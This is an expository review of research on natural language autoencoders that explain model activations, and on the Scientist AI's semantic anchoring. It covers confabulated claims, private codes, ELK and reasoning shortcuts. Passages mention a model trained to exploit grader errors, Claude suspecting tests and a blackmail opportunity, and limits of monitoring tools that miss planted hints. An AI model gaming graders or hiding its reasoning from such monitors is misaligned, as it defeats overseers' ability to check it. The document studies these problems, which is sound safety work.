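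*Understanding Confabulation and Rethinking Reconstruction in Activation Explanations* (Lek, Xia and colleagues, 2026) examines explanations from four autoencoders that Anthropic has released for open models. A language model split each explanation into single claims and checked them against the source text. Between 76 and 93 percent of the claims were unsupported or contradicted. That figure somewhat overstates how much was invented, because a claim about what the model expects to come next can be true of the model without having any support in the source. The explanations were still informative. A reader given only the explanation could pick the true continuation of the source from ten candidates at least 96 percent of the time.

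Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found that the rate of false claims stayed roughly constant during training. When Lek and colleagues repeated the training on three open models, the rate rose as reconstruction improved. The teams used different models and graders, so it isn't clear why their results differ, but neither found that better reconstruction made the claims more accurate.

### The same score with the meanings swapped

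*On the Monitorability of Natural Language Autoencoders* (Denamganaï, 2026) proves that a reconstruction score can't show whether the words in an explanation have their ordinary meanings.

Suppose a model's activation is (1, 0) when the model treats a situation as a test and (0, 1) when it treats the situation as real, and that the two activations are equally common. The verbalizer uses only two words, "test" and "real". Now suppose the two words are swapped in everything the verbalizer writes, and the reconstructor swaps them back before it reconstructs the activation.

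| Activation | Original text | Rebuilt activation | Swapped text | Rebuilt activation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (1, 0), a test | "test" | (0.9, 0.1) | "real" | (0.9, 0.1) |
| (0, 1), real | "real" | (0.2, 0.8) | "test" | (0.2, 0.8) |

In both versions, the squared errors are 0.02 and 0.08, with an average of 0.05. The average activation is (0.5, 0.5), so the variance is 0.5 and the fraction of variance explained is 0.9. But someone who reads the swapped texts as ordinary English will be wrong about every situation.

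The general proof is equally short. Let $V$ be the verbalizer, and let $\sigma$ be any one-to-one exchange of texts. The new verbalizer is $\sigma \circ V$ and the new reconstructor is $R \circ \sigma^{-1}$. Running one after the other gives

$$(R \circ \sigma^{-1}) \circ (\sigma \circ V) = R \circ V$$

Every activation therefore leads to the same guess as before, so any score based on the guesses stays the same. This is a reparametrization like those of the exam models, with the text as the latent variable and the reconstructor as the mixing function. Reconstruction alone identifies the text only up to an arbitrary exchange of meanings.

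In practice, the explanations are in English because of the summaries and the KL penalty, which act as a prior. As with any choice between equivalent models, training may not correct a mistake in the prior. Denamganaï cites an experiment by Zhang and Turner, who trained one autoencoder from ordinary summaries and another from deliberately implausible ones. The two autoencoders explained almost the same fraction of variance, 0.70 and 0.68, but a language model judged 7.6 percent of the first one's claims plausible and 0.7 percent of the second one's. The theorem doesn't establish how often training produces misleading conventions, and among the autoencoders that people build, better reconstruction might still tend to go with more accurate text.

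Šekrst and Geld make a related point without the mathematics. Successful reconstruction shows that a text contains enough information to identify an activation, but a text can do that without describing the activation, just as a number plate identifies a car without describing it.

### Changing one claim at a time

Dingeto (2026), in *Train the Model, Not the Reader*, tested how much reconstruction depends on the content of individual claims. He used the released autoencoder for Qwen2.5-7B, a small open model, and 1,517 specific claims from its explanations of web texts. A language model changed one claim at a time to a false alternative, and Dingeto measured whether the rebuilt activation became less accurate. One editing model often rewrote the surrounding words too, which made reconstruction seem about seven times as dependent on the claims, so he used another that made clean edits 99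 percent of the time.

The reconstructor recovered activations from their explanations with a score of 0.84, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. But changing a claim in an explanation lowered the score by more than 0.05 in only 2.1 percent of cases (4.2 percent with a threshold of 0.02, and 1.6 percent with 0.10). Rewording the whole explanation preserved 89 percent of the score, while masking its content words preserved only 4 percent. The reconstructor therefore uses the general meaning of the explanation and almost none of its specific facts.

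The 2 percent is a lower bound. In a related control, reconstruction detected a topic known to be in the activation only 28 percent of the time. If the test of single claims misses as much, the true share would be about 7.5 percent. The test may also miss facts that an explanation repeats, because the other mentions remain after the edit. Even so, the figure means that a high score is hardly any evidence for a particular claim. It doesn't mean that 98 percent of the claims are false, since a true claim may make little difference to the guess.

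### Private codes

The two-word example requires someone to exchange the words on purpose, but Dingeto found that something similar can arise by itself. He trained small models on artificial stories built from a template, so he knew the true content of every activation, and then trained an autoencoder on each model. In one story, Mia is in a forest with a compass. The explanation placed her at a market with a mirror and said that she paints, although the model hadn't yet reached the part of the story that describes her activity. The activation reconstructed from this explanation scored 0.94. Replacing "market", "mirror" or "paint" with another word lowered the score by between 0.10 and 0.14, so the reconstructor was relying on these words even though all of them were false.

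Dingeto calls such wording a private code. Codes appeared in all five runs with standard training. To check that they were private, he replaced the reconstructor with one trained separately. In the parts of the story with codes, the share of words that reconstruction depended on fell from 53–89 percent to 8–23 percent. True claims kept their influence on reconstruction, so the new reconstructor wasn't just worse at using the explanations.

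Denamganaï looked for codes in two released autoencoders, for Qwen2.5-7B and Gemma-3-12B, by swapping their reconstructors. He used each reconstructor to compare candidate descriptions of a conversation with the verbalizer's text. Qwen's own reconstructor was no better than Gemma's on Qwen's texts, so there was no sign of a code. Gemma's own reconstructor was 12 percentage points better than Qwen's on Gemma's texts, but it did 18 points worse when Denamganaï reworded the true descriptions, a result he can't explain. The Gemma results are at most evidence of a code tied to particular wording.

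The findings are compatible, because Dingeto's own audit of the Qwen autoencoder also found that the score depends mainly on general meaning. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues report that rewording Claude's explanations, or translating them into French, reduces the score only slightly. These tests can detect a code in the choice or order of words, but they might miss one based on their meanings. For example, if "market" stands for a forest, the reconstructor may interpret the French word for "market" the same way. Using a different reconstructor is the better test, provided the two reconstructors haven't learned the same misleading convention.

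Small models with a vocabulary of a few dozen words may be especially prone to using words as codes. But Dingeto's autoencoders also began by learning correct descriptions, so starting this way doesn't guarantee that the words keep their meanings.

### Telling a true account from a close rival

An explanation could contain many errors and still help a reader decide what is true. Denamganaï tested this on 96 conversations for Qwen and 93 for Gemma. For each conversation, a language model wrote short true accounts of the topic, the kind of exchange, and what the user and the assistant did. It then wrote up to eight altered versions of each account by changing one or two claims, for instance turning a "reality-shifting" adventure into a "time-traveling" one. A reader had to rank the true account above the altered versions, using either the explanation of one activation near the end of the conversation,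 the activation itself, or the transcript.

Some rivals look wrong even to someone with no evidence. Denamganaï therefore also gave each reader the evidence from a different conversation, and counted only the improvement over that floor:

$$\text{gain} = \frac{\text{score} - \text{floor}}{1 - \text{floor}}$$

The score is the share of rivals ranked below the true account. A language model that read Qwen's explanations scored 0.615 against a floor of 0.563, which is 12 percent of the possible gain above the floor (0.052/0.437). In a separate test, readers had to tell the true account from accounts of other conversations, where chance is 0.5. The results for Qwen were as follows.

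| Reader and evidence | Score against other conversations | Gain against close rivals | Gain with the true account reworded |
|---|---|---|---|
| Language model, transcript | 0.97 | 99.7% | 91.8% |
| Language model, explanation | 0.86 | 12.0% | 12.5% |
| Qwen's reconstructor, explanation | 0.79 | 17.8% | 2.0% |
| Linear probe, activation | 0.86 | 17.3% | 4.9% |

The last two readers lost nearly all of their advantage when the true account no longer shared its wording with the rival accounts, and the remainder was indistinguishable from zero. Gemma's explanations helped the language model more, with a gain of about 25 percent.

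The comparison with the transcript is a little unfair, because a judge with access to the transcript had already removed any rivals that it couldn't reject. No explanation could have beaten the transcript anyway. If $Y$ is a fact that the transcript $T$ settles, then

$$I(Y; t) \le I(Y; h) \le I(Y; T)$$

where $I$ measures how much one thing reveals about another. The model computes the activation from the transcript, and the verbalizer writes the text from the activation, so information about $Y$ can only be lost on the way. The poor result for the linear probe suggests that a good part of it never reaches the activation, or at least not in a form that is easy to read. Dingeto similarly found that probes recovered specific facts from single activations about a third as well as the general topic. When the verbalizer invents a name, the activation may not have contained one.

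In a second experiment, the verbalizer left out information that was in the activations. Denamganaï gave the models multiple-choice questions with planted hints and tested whether readers could tell when a hint had caused the answer. Linear probes could partly detect this from the activations, with scores between 0.72 and 0.87, where chance is 0.5. None of the 1,095 explanations mentioned a hint, and readers of the explanations gained at most 8 percent. The experiment covers only one position in each prompt, so explanations from other positions might have mentioned a hint.

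### Asking questions about an activation

An activation oracle is a language model trained to answer questions about activations, such as "What language is this text in?" It learns from examples with known answers, so researchers can ask about a property of interest instead of hoping that the verbalizer will mention it. Denamganaï reports that oracles have recovered secrets that researchers had trained into a model and that never appeared in its conversations.

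He gave an oracle for Gemma the general request "Describe this text". A language model that read the oracle's answers gained 19 percent against close rivals, somewhat less than with the autoencoder's explanations. The oracle's training didn't cover this use, so specific questions might have given better results. But an oracle that doesn't find the answer to a specific question in the activation can guess a plausible one from the question. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found that rewording a question changed their oracles' scores by up to 10 points. They consider an autoencoder's unprompted mention of a topic stronger evidence than an oracle's answer to a question about it.

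### Better targets, more input or a different model

Lek and colleagues attribute part of the problem to requiring the reconstructor to make a single guess. Suppose an activation is equally likely to point right, left, up or down, and the text correctly narrows this to "horizontal". The average of right and left is zero, the same as the average of all four directions. The best single guess of length 1 therefore has an expected squared error of 2 with or without the text, so the verbalizer gets no reward for a true and useful statement. If the reconstructor instead gives a probability to each direction, the text raises the probability of the correct direction from 1/4 to 1/2, and the verbalizer can earn a reward of $\log 2$.

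Their version, Flow-NLA, does this by adding noise to the activation and training the reconstructor to remove it with the help of the text. Compared with standard training, Flow-NLA reduced the share of unsupported or contradicted claims from 84 to 72 percent for Qwen, from 78 to 61 percent for Gemma, and from 81 to 73 percent for a third model, Apertus. Most claims still lacked support, and the explanations remained about as informative. The relabelling proof also applies to the new reward, because the reconstructor can undo an exchange of words before removing the noise, just as it could before guessing the activation.

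In *Evaluating and Improving Natural Language Autoencoders*, Bazzani and Mossing (2026) give the verbalizer activations from 28 layers of Qwen3-8B and a weighted average of earlier positions, while the reconstructor still rebuilds only one activation. They also add a reward for claims that a language model judges to be true. When they applied this reward throughout training, the explanations became vague. For example, the verbalizer described an announcement from a Korean language programme as an "academic event or presentation announcement". Applying the reward only for the last 50 steps made claims more accurate without making them vague. The combined method did better on most of their tests, but not at showing whether a misleading hint had caused a wrong answer.

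Their results are also evidence against simply training for longer. Scores on all of their tests improved during the first 100 steps. After that, the explanations became worse at indicating how the model had solved a mathematics problem and when the author of a passage had lived, although reconstruction kept improving. Bazzani and Mossing suggest that the verbalizer drops information that contributes little to reconstruction. For hints, they think the activations may hold little information about what the model would otherwise have done. Denamganaï used probes and found some of this information in his two models, so that can't be the whole explanation.

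Dingeto changes the model under study instead. His method, RECAP, trains the model with small added linear predictors that keep chosen facts easy to read from its activations. In the artificial stories, explanations from new autoencoders gave these facts correctly almost every time, and the private codes disappeared in all five runs. The results were weaker for Pythia-160M, a model trained on ordinary text. About 45 percent of the words that the verbalizer named as recent context were correct, compared with 6 percent without RECAP. A separate probe read the same facts far more reliably.

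For 64 chosen words, any harm to the model's predictions was too small to distinguish from zero. But most of the benefit vanished within 250 steps of further training without the predictors, so developers would have to keep them running. They would also have to choose the facts in advance, and so lose the main advantage of an autoencoder, which is that it can reveal something nobody thought to look for. And a fact that is easy to read may have no effect on what the model does. When Dingeto altered the activations that stored the chosen facts, the model's behaviour hardly changed.

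### A source of hypotheses

These explanations may be most useful for suggesting what to investigate. An early version of Claude Opus 4.6 sometimes answered English prompts in Russian. The explanations referred to Russian even before the prompt mentioned vodka, the most obvious hint of Russian. This led the researchers to suspect that some training examples paired a translated prompt with an answer still in its original language. They searched the training data and found such examples, so their conclusion doesn't depend on the explanations being correct.

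When explanations are used this way, a false one wastes some effort, while a true one can save a long search. In a test by Fraser-Taliente and colleagues, AI agents had to find out why a model misbehaved. Its developers had trained it to exploit known errors in the system that graded its answers. Agents with an autoencoder could discover this without access to the training data, but a sparse autoencoder didn't reliably help. The choice of layer mattered, since explanations from an autoencoder for a later layer mentioned some of the model's odd habits but not their common cause. Successful cases like these don't show how many suggestions were unhelpful.

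The hypothesis that Claude suspects it is being tested is much harder to check than the one about Russian. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues examined whether explanations reveal this suspicion by making prompts more realistic, comparing tests with ordinary use, and steering the model towards or away from the idea of being tested. Signs of suspicion in the explanations rose and fell as expected. Šekrst and Geld object that a state that only registered artificial-looking prompts would have changed in the same way. The evidence supports using the explanations to compare one test with another, but it doesn't establish what the model believes.

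Drawing conclusions from what the explanations leave out is even riskier. In one test, Claude had the opportunity to blackmail an engineer, and it wrote that it suspected a test more often than the sampled explanations showed any sign of this suspicion. The researchers had explained only 50 positions in each long answer, but even the explanations for positions right next to the written suspicion didn't mention it.

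## Hypotheses in words as latent variables, and what fixes their meaning

A natural language autoencoder writes texts that describe activations, but a sentence can also be a hypothesis about the world. Suppose a story begins with a hungry cat and ends with the cat sleepy and no longer hungry. The sentence "She ate a mouse" would explain the change. It doesn't appear in the story, so it is a latent variable whose value is a piece of text.

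Hu, Jain and colleagues (2023), in *Amortizing intractable inference in large language models*, write the probability of an ending $y$ after a beginning $x$ as a sum over every text $z$ that might come between them:

$$p(y \mid x) = \sum_z p(z \mid x)\,p(y \mid x, z)$$

A language model can compute both factors for any given $z$, because each is the probability of one text following another. As in the exam example, dividing one term by the total gives the posterior:

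$$p(z \mid x, y) = \frac{p(z \mid x)\,p(y \mid x, z)}{p(y \mid x)}$$

Sampling from this posterior is hard because a language model writes from left to right, while a good $z$ has to fit an ending that comes after it. There are also far too many possible texts to sum the numerator over all of them. Hu and colleagues therefore use a generative flow network, a method that trains a copy of the model to write each explanation $z$ with a probability proportional to its numerator. If only three explanations were possible, with numerators of 0.06, 0.03 and 0.01, the copy would learn to write them 60, 30 and 10 percent of the time. Ordinary reinforcement learning maximizes reward, so the copy might learn to write only the first.

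They tested the method on GPT-J, a 6-billion-parameter model. To decide whether a film review was subjective or objective, the sampler wrote ten possible reasons, the model gave an answer after each, and the most common answer was used. With ten labelled reviews for training, the method was right 71 percent of the time, compared with 64 percent for ordinary fine-tuning. With 50 labelled reviews, ordinary fine-tuning did slightly better. In arithmetic, where $z$ was a series of steps with a calculator, the method solved 41 percent of problems longer than any in training, compared with 13 percent for fine-tuning and 6 percent for ordinary reinforcement learning. Reinforcement learning produced steps that earned high rewards but weren't valid uses of the calculator.

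### Only the sum meets the data

As with the school's records, we can check only the total, $p(y \mid x)$, against the labels on the reviews. Suppose there are only two possible reasons, "It expresses feelings" and "It reports facts". Here are three models of the same review.

| Model | "It expresses feelings": probability, chance of "subjective" | "It reports facts": probability, chance of "subjective" | Total chance of "subjective" |
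|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.9, 0.95 | 0.1, 0.15 | 0.87 |
| B | 0.1, 0.15 | 0.9, 0.95 | 0.87 |
| C | 0.5, 0.87 | 0.5, 0.87 | 0.87 |

Model B swaps the two sentences, as in the relabelling theorem for explanations of activations. In model C, the reason does not affect the answer.

In Hu and colleagues' basic method, the language model that supplies both factors stays fixed while the sampler learns, so the sentences keep the meanings they had in ordinary text. In an optional further step, they also train the language model on the sampled sentences, which raised accuracy with ten labelled reviews from 71 to 75 percent. Repeating that step many times could in principle change what the sentences mean, since the labels would still constrain only the total.

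### The Scientist AI

A system that learns the meanings of its sentences from scratch has no fixed language model to keep those meanings from changing. *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor* (Bengio, Richardson and colleagues, 2026) proposes such a system, the Scientist AI. Yoshua Bengio founded a nonprofit, LawZero, to build it. The system would give honest probabilities, which people could use, for example, to block an AI agent's action when the probability of harm is too high.

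Its central component, the Predictor, takes a statement and a context and returns the probability that the statement is true. In an example from LawZero's *The Case for Scientist AI*, the input is "It will rain in Montreal on 1 January 2030" and the output is 0.05. Training pushes the Predictor towards the Bayesian posterior for a fixed data set. Another component, the Explainer, proposes latent statements that bear on the question, such as a proof sketch when the question is whether a conjecture is true. The Predictor assigns probabilities to these statements and averages over them to approximate the sum over $z$. Fornasiere, Richardson and colleagues (2026), in *The Scientist AI*, compare this arrangement to a prover that need not be trusted and a verifier that checks the proof.

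The training data separate what people have said from what is true. A record is either a factual observation, such as a direct measurement, a program's output or a proven theorem, or a communication act, such as "The Flat Earth Society stated in 2025 that the Earth is constantly accelerating upward". The record of a communication act is true even if the claim in it is false. If the internet filled up with claims that the Earth is flat, a model trained on plain text would tend to repeat them, but Fornasiere and colleagues argue that the Scientist AI would only learn more about the people making them.

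To find out what the Predictor has learned about $x$, a user asks about "x", not about "someone claimed x". But most records are communication acts, so on many subjects few or no records state $x$ as a fact. Since Bengio and colleagues also don't start from a pre-trained language model, the Predictor has to learn what "x" means mainly from records of people claiming it.

### The argument from compression

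Bengio and colleagues call their solution semantic anchoring. The argument runs as follows.

1. Every record either states a fact or reports a communication act, and its syntax shows which.
2. When a record reports that someone claimed $x$, the Explainer has to include the truth of $x$ among its latent variables. Training then adjusts the probability of $x$ even on subjects without factual records.
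3. The same words name $x$ in factual records, in claims and in the latent variable.
4. One variable for the truth of $x$ explains many records at once, including paraphrases, translations, measurements and claims by different people. Causal models with such variables therefore come to dominate the posterior.
5. If the variable had a different meaning, the model would need a longer description and would fit some of the related records worse.
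6. With enough data and computation, the Predictor approaches this posterior, and it can apply the factual syntax to kinds of statement that it has rarely seen as facts.

When a user asks for the probability of $x$, the answer would then be the probability that $x$ is true in the ordinary sense.

The first three steps are design features that engineers can enforce, although Bengio and colleagues have so far only specified what the program that sorts the records should do. The other steps are assumptions. Bengio and colleagues support them with informal arguments and say that anyone who builds the system should test them where possible.

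A small calculation shows why the fourth step is plausible. Suppose 30 doctors write about a drug, and all of them say that it lowers blood pressure. A model that treats each statement as a separate coin toss needs 30 bits to encode them. A second model has one variable for whether the drug works and assumes that each doctor is right 90 percent of the time. It needs 1 bit for the variable and 0.15 bits for each statement, or 5.6 bits in all. Even if describing the extra variable takes another 10 bits, the second model uses about 14 fewer bits than the first. Under a prior that halves a model's probability for each extra bit of description, the second model is about 20,000 times more probable given the statements.

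However, the calculation would be the same if the variable stood for "doctors believe that the drug lowers blood pressure". Bengio and colleagues compare factual variables with communication acts, which have to account for each context separately. But a shared belief is a fact about people's minds, not a communication act, and it explains what they say in many contexts. It might even be a natural latent in Wentworth and Lorell's sense, since separate groups of texts can each reveal it. Factual variables could therefore dominate the posterior, as the argument assumes, while the variable labelled "the drug lowers blood pressure" stands for the belief.

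Measurements that contradict what people believe can distinguish between the two meanings. Suppose the data contain 1,000 measured facts, and people are wrong about 20 of them. One Predictor takes "x" to mean $x$ and gives each fact a probability of 0.99. Another takes "x" to mean "people believe x" and gives each belief a probability of 0.99, so it gives the 20 facts that people get wrong a probability of only 0.01. On each of those facts, the second Predictor does worse than the first by $\log_2(0.99/0.01)$, or 6.6 bits. The total of 133 bits would outweigh almost any advantage it had elsewhere.

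A hybrid meaning would avoid this problem. "x" could mean $x$ wherever instruments have settled whether $x$ is true, and "people believe x" everywhere else. The hybrid fits every record as well as the intended meaning does, so only the prior can make it less probable. If describing the exception takes 20 extra bits, the hybrid is about a million times less probable than the intended meaning. But this penalty doesn't grow with the amount of data, and it depends on how one measures description length.

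### Kilograms and pounds

Bengio and colleagues accept that nobody can tell some causal models apart. For example, one model might say that an object's mass in kilograms causes its mass in pounds, and another might say the reverse. Both models give the same pairs of numbers, and nobody can change one mass without changing the other. The proposal excludes causal models in which an effect comes before its cause, but that excludes neither model here because the two masses exist at the same time. This ambiguity is harmless, since no real action would have different results in the two models.

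The same limit applies to more important questions, such as what people intend and believe. Bengio and colleagues require the data to reveal, in the long run, everything about the causal model that observable variables can reveal. They count intentions and beliefs as unobservable, so two models that differ only about these may both fit the data, and an ideal Predictor would then use both. Fornasiere and colleagues describe a case in which two theories fit all past observations equally well, and the Scientist AI averages over them without looking for an experiment to separate them. Averaging is an honest way to handle the ambiguity, but the weights come from the prior.

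### Two switches, a lamp and a bell

Semantic anchoring depends on relations between sentences, and a simple example shows how far such relations can fix meanings. A staircase has one switch at the bottom and one at the top, and the lamp follows the XOR rule, so it is on when exactly one switch is up. A program knows the rule, sees photographs of the switches, and learns whether the lamp was on. It has to work out when to apply the words "the lower switch is up" ($c_1$) and "the upper switch is up" ($c_2$), where 1 stands for true and 0 for false. If it confuses up with down for both switches, it still predicts the lamp perfectly:

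$$(1 - c_1) \oplus (1 - c_2) = c_1 \oplus c_2$$

Now add a bell that rings only when both switches are up, which is the relation AND.

| True positions (lower, upper) | Lamp | Bell | Flipped reading | Lamp predicted | Bell predicted |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| down, down | off | silent | up, up | off | rings |
| down, up | on | silent | up, down | on | silent |
| up, down | on | silent | down, up | on | silent |
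| up, up | off | rings | down, down | off | silent |

The flipped reading gets the bell wrong in the first and last rows, so observing the bell as well as the lamp rules it out.

This assumes that the program reads each switch separately. If it reads the whole photograph at once, it can give any of four descriptions to each of four situations, which makes 256 readings. *Symbol Grounding in Neuro-Symbolic AI* (2025), an introduction to the subject, shows that 16 of them predict XOR perfectly, but only one is right. The bell reduces the 16 to four. When both switches are up or both are down, only one description is now possible, but each mixed situation can still get either mixed description. One of the three remaining incorrect readings swaps the upper and lower switches everywhere, and no further device that treats the two switches alike could rule it out.

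### Reasoning shortcuts

Marconato and others study neuro-symbolic systems, in which a neural network recognises concepts in an image and logical rules turn the concepts into a prediction. They use the term *reasoning shortcut* for a wrong reading of the concepts that still gives the right predictions. *Not All Neuro-Symbolic Concepts Are Created Equal* (2023) uses the example of a car that has to stop for pedestrians and for red lights. A network that classifies pedestrians as red lights will still stop whenever it should, even on an exhaustive set of training images. *Symbol Grounding in Neuro-Symbolic AI* points out that if the same concepts were reused in an ambulance that may cross red lights in an emergency, it would drive on when there are people in the road.

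Trained systems do learn such shortcuts. *Neuro-Symbolic Reasoning Shortcuts* (2023) found them in DeepProbLog, a neuro-symbolic system, on a task based on the XOR of three bits.

*Constraint-Based Analysis of Reasoning Shortcuts in Neurosymbolic Learning* (Takemura, Inoue and Nishino, 2026) traces shortcuts to symmetries in the rules. In one example, a network has to label four kinds of image with the digits 0 to 3. The only rules are that the first and fourth digits add up to 3, and so do the second and third. If each digit occurs once, eight labellings fit. Labelling the second image as 1 leaves two. (The paper gives four, which is the number if digits may repeat.) Takemura and colleagues prove that checking whether a set of rules allows any shortcut is coNP-complete, which means no known method is fast for every large set of rules. In favourable cases a few direct labels remove all the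 ambiguity, but in the worst case every ambiguous kind of image needs its own label.

*Symbol Grounding in Neuro-Symbolic AI* also states a positive theorem. It assumes that no definite misreading fits the rules, and that a system always becomes less confident in its answer when it splits its probability between concepts that imply different answers. Under these assumptions, every system that predicts the answers perfectly has learned the right concepts.

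These results partly support semantic anchoring, because additional relations can rule out wrong meanings. But they assume the rules are known and correct, whereas the Scientist AI has to learn its rules along with its concepts. A program that could choose its own rule for the bell might confuse up with down and learn that the bell rings when both switches are "down". Its predictions about the lamp and the bell would all still be right. Direct labels still help, since one correctly labelled photograph of each switch would expose the mistake. Factual records provide such labels for the Scientist AI, but only on subjects where those records exist.

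### What people would say

In 2021, Paul Christiano, Ajeya Cotra and Mark Xu described the problem of *eliciting latent knowledge*. In their example, an AI guards a diamond in a vault and predicts what a camera will show. People train it to answer the question "Is the diamond still there?" in cases where they can check the answer. The AI could get every training case right either by reporting what its own model of the vault implies or by reporting what a person watching the camera would conclude. The two answers differ only if something fools the person, such as a picture of the diamond that a thief puts in front of the camera, and people can't supply correct labels for those cases.

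This is again the ambiguity between $x$ and "people believe x". Christiano and his co-authors worried that a preference for simple models might favour the wrong answer. The Scientist AI already has to model what people would say, to account for communication acts, so using "x" to mean "people would say x" may take few extra bits. The intended meaning may require a long translation from the Predictor's model of the world into human terms. If so, the 20 bits in the earlier calculation would count against the intended meaning.

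Bengio and colleagues reply that the Predictor's latent variables are statements in ordinary language. The Explainer has to state the ones it relies on, their probabilities feed into the prediction, and training penalises a rationale that doesn't support its conclusion. This helps if the network's information about the theft is stored as a sentence with its ordinary meaning, but not if "the diamond is gone" has come to mean "a person would conclude that the diamond is gone", because a rationale made of such sentences can still be coherent. Bengio and colleagues accept that this only partly solves the problem, since a network may also contain knowledge that it can't express in words.

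Bengio (2025) settles for a weaker guarantee in the talk *Disentangling Agency & Predictive Power Without Solving ELK*. The system may not reveal everything it knows, but people can trust its answer when it gives high confidence that a statement is true or false. The later proof compares the Predictor with the ideal posterior and shows that, with enough training, cases in which the Predictor is confident and the posterior isn't become very rare. But if the posterior itself attaches the wrong meaning to a sentence, a confident answer can match the posterior and still be false. The guarantee is most convincing for theorems and the outputs of programs, where the rules of proof and computation largely fix what a statement means.

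After the talk, someone asked Bengio which part of the research might prove hardest. He answered that the meanings of latent variables might drift. He has arguments that they shouldn't, but said he couldn't completely rule it out.

Bengio and colleagues also argue that isolated misreadings would do little damage, because a disaster would require the Predictor to underestimate danger many times in a coordinated way. In their illustration, if 10,000 safety judgements each had an independent 1 percent chance of the relevant error, the chance of all the errors occurring would be $10^{-20000}$. Their theorem doesn't assume independence, however, and one wrong meaning would make the errors strongly dependent. If "this will cause harm" meant "people will notice harm", the Predictor could underestimate every hidden harm at once, and the whole pattern would be about as likely as a single misreading.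 As a further safeguard, they want doubts about what a sentence means to appear as uncertainty about whether it is true, which would make the system more cautious. This works only if the Predictor still assigns some probability to the intended meaning.

### Tests of meaning

Bengio and colleagues suggest inspecting samples from the Explainer and checking whether answers stay the same when statements are paraphrased or translated. They also suggest checking whether the Predictor respects contradictions and entailments, comparing its answers about "x" and "someone claimed x", and testing the factual syntax on subjects where the training data contained mostly claims.

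Many of these tests would miss a Predictor that reports common belief, because people who believe a claim usually also accept its translation and reject its denial. A more useful test would use questions where measurements in the data imply one answer but nearly everyone gives another. In his talk, Bengio suggested checking that the sentences mean the same as they do to an ordinary language model. That could detect a bizarre meaning, but it might miss a Predictor that reports common belief, because ordinary language models learn from what people write.

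### Searching for truth without labels

Research on activations shows how little consistency alone can guarantee. In 2022, Burns and colleagues tried to find a representation of truth in language models without using any labels. They turned each question into two statements, $x^+$ with the answer "yes" and $x^-$ with the answer "no". They then trained a probe $p$ on the activations to minimise

$$\big(p(x^+) + p(x^-) - 1\big)^2 + \min\big(p(x^+),\, p(x^-)\big)^2$$

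The first term is zero if the two probabilities add up to 1, and the second is zero if one of them is 0. A probe for truth makes both terms zero, since exactly one of the statements is true.

Farquhar and colleagues proved in 2023 that a probe can reach an equally low loss by tracking any other yes-or-no property of the question. For example, let $h$ be 1 if the question has an even number of words and 0 otherwise. A probe with $p(x^+) = h$ and $p(x^-) = 1 - h$ has a loss of zero. In experiments, they added either "banana" or "shed" at random to each question, and probes often learned to detect the word instead of the answer. When they added the opinion of a character called Alice, probes often learned to detect her opinion.

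The Scientist AI would face many more constraints than this probe did. Adding entailments between statements would rule out the "banana" feature, because whether a question contains that word is unrelated to what entails what. But Alice's opinions may be as consistent as the truth, in which case more logical constraints wouldn't exclude them.

Later results are more encouraging. Also in 2023, Mallen and colleagues trained models to make systematic errors whenever the name "Bob" appeared in the prompt. Probes trained with labels on prompts without "Bob" usually recovered the right answer even when the model gave a wrong one, often on questions harder than the labelled ones. In 2025, Wen and colleagues again worked without labels, searching for answers that were logically consistent and that the model could predict from one another. On mathematics problems and questions about common misconceptions,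 this worked about as well as training on correct labels.

The result on misconceptions supports the argument from compression, because mutual predictability led to the truth rather than the popular error. The support is limited, since a lot of internet text corrects well-known misconceptions. The method also failed on a concept that wasn't already prominent in the model, an arbitrary preference for poems that mention the sun. Both teams used models trained on vast amounts of human text, whereas Bengio and colleagues want to train the Predictor from scratch.

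### Putnam's cats and cherries

In the early 1980s, the philosopher Hilary Putnam argued that no collection of true sentences can determine what its words refer to. Imagine a world that contains only a sleeping cat and a red cherry. Let "the cat" refer to the cherry, and "the cherry" to the cat. Let "is asleep" apply to the partner of anything that sleeps, and "is red" to the partner of anything red, where the cat and the cherry are each other's partners. "The cat is asleep" now means that the cherry is the partner of a sleeping thing, which is true. More generally, for any permutation $\pi$ of the objects in a world,

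$$\pi(a) \in \pi(P) \iff a \in P$$

where $a$ is the object that a name refers to and $P$ is the set of objects to which a predicate applies. Every sentence keeps its truth value, and one can do the same for every possible world.

This exchange changes what the parts of a sentence refer to, but not the circumstances in which the whole sentence is true, so the Predictor's probabilities and all decisions based on them stay the same. The flipped switches and the stolen diamond are more serious for the Scientist AI, because in those cases whole sentences get the wrong truth value.

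Putnam's broader argument covers those cases too. If the evidence doesn't settle whether a sentence is true, one interpretation of its words can fit all the evidence and make it true, while another fits equally well and makes it false. An obvious reply is that causes determine reference, so that "cat" refers to cats because cats cause people to use the word. Putnam answered that this only adds another sentence to the theory, and that one can reinterpret the word "cause" like any other. In 1984, the philosopher David Lewis objected that the causal reply does more than add a sentence. If causes determine reference, a correct interpretation has to respect the actual causal connections, whatever anyone writes about them. The Predictor has some connections of this sort through its factual records, which come from instruments and programs.

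Lewis also gave a reply based on natural properties, which mark real similarities between things. Other properties are arbitrary, such as being green until 2030 and blue afterwards. On his view, among the interpretations that fit what people say, the correct one assigns words the most natural properties as their meanings. "Green" therefore means green, even though the arbitrary property also fits all observations so far.

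A prior that favours short descriptions could serve the same purpose for the Scientist AI, and it would probably reject both the cat and cherry exchange and the hybrid meaning. But the length of a description depends on the language. If a language had basic words for "green until 2030 and blue afterwards" and "blue until 2030 and green afterwards", "green" would need a longer definition. Switching programming languages changes the length of the shortest description of anything by at most the length of a translation program, but that program can easily be longer than 20 bits.

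Bengio and colleagues allow causal models in natural language, mathematics and code, where familiar properties already have short names. "People believe x" is also short, and belief is hardly an arbitrary property, but Lewis could still rank it below many physical properties because defining belief in terms of basic physics would take an extremely long definition. A Predictor that already has variables for people's beliefs doesn't need to repeat that definition, so a prior based on length could favour a meaning that Lewis would reject.
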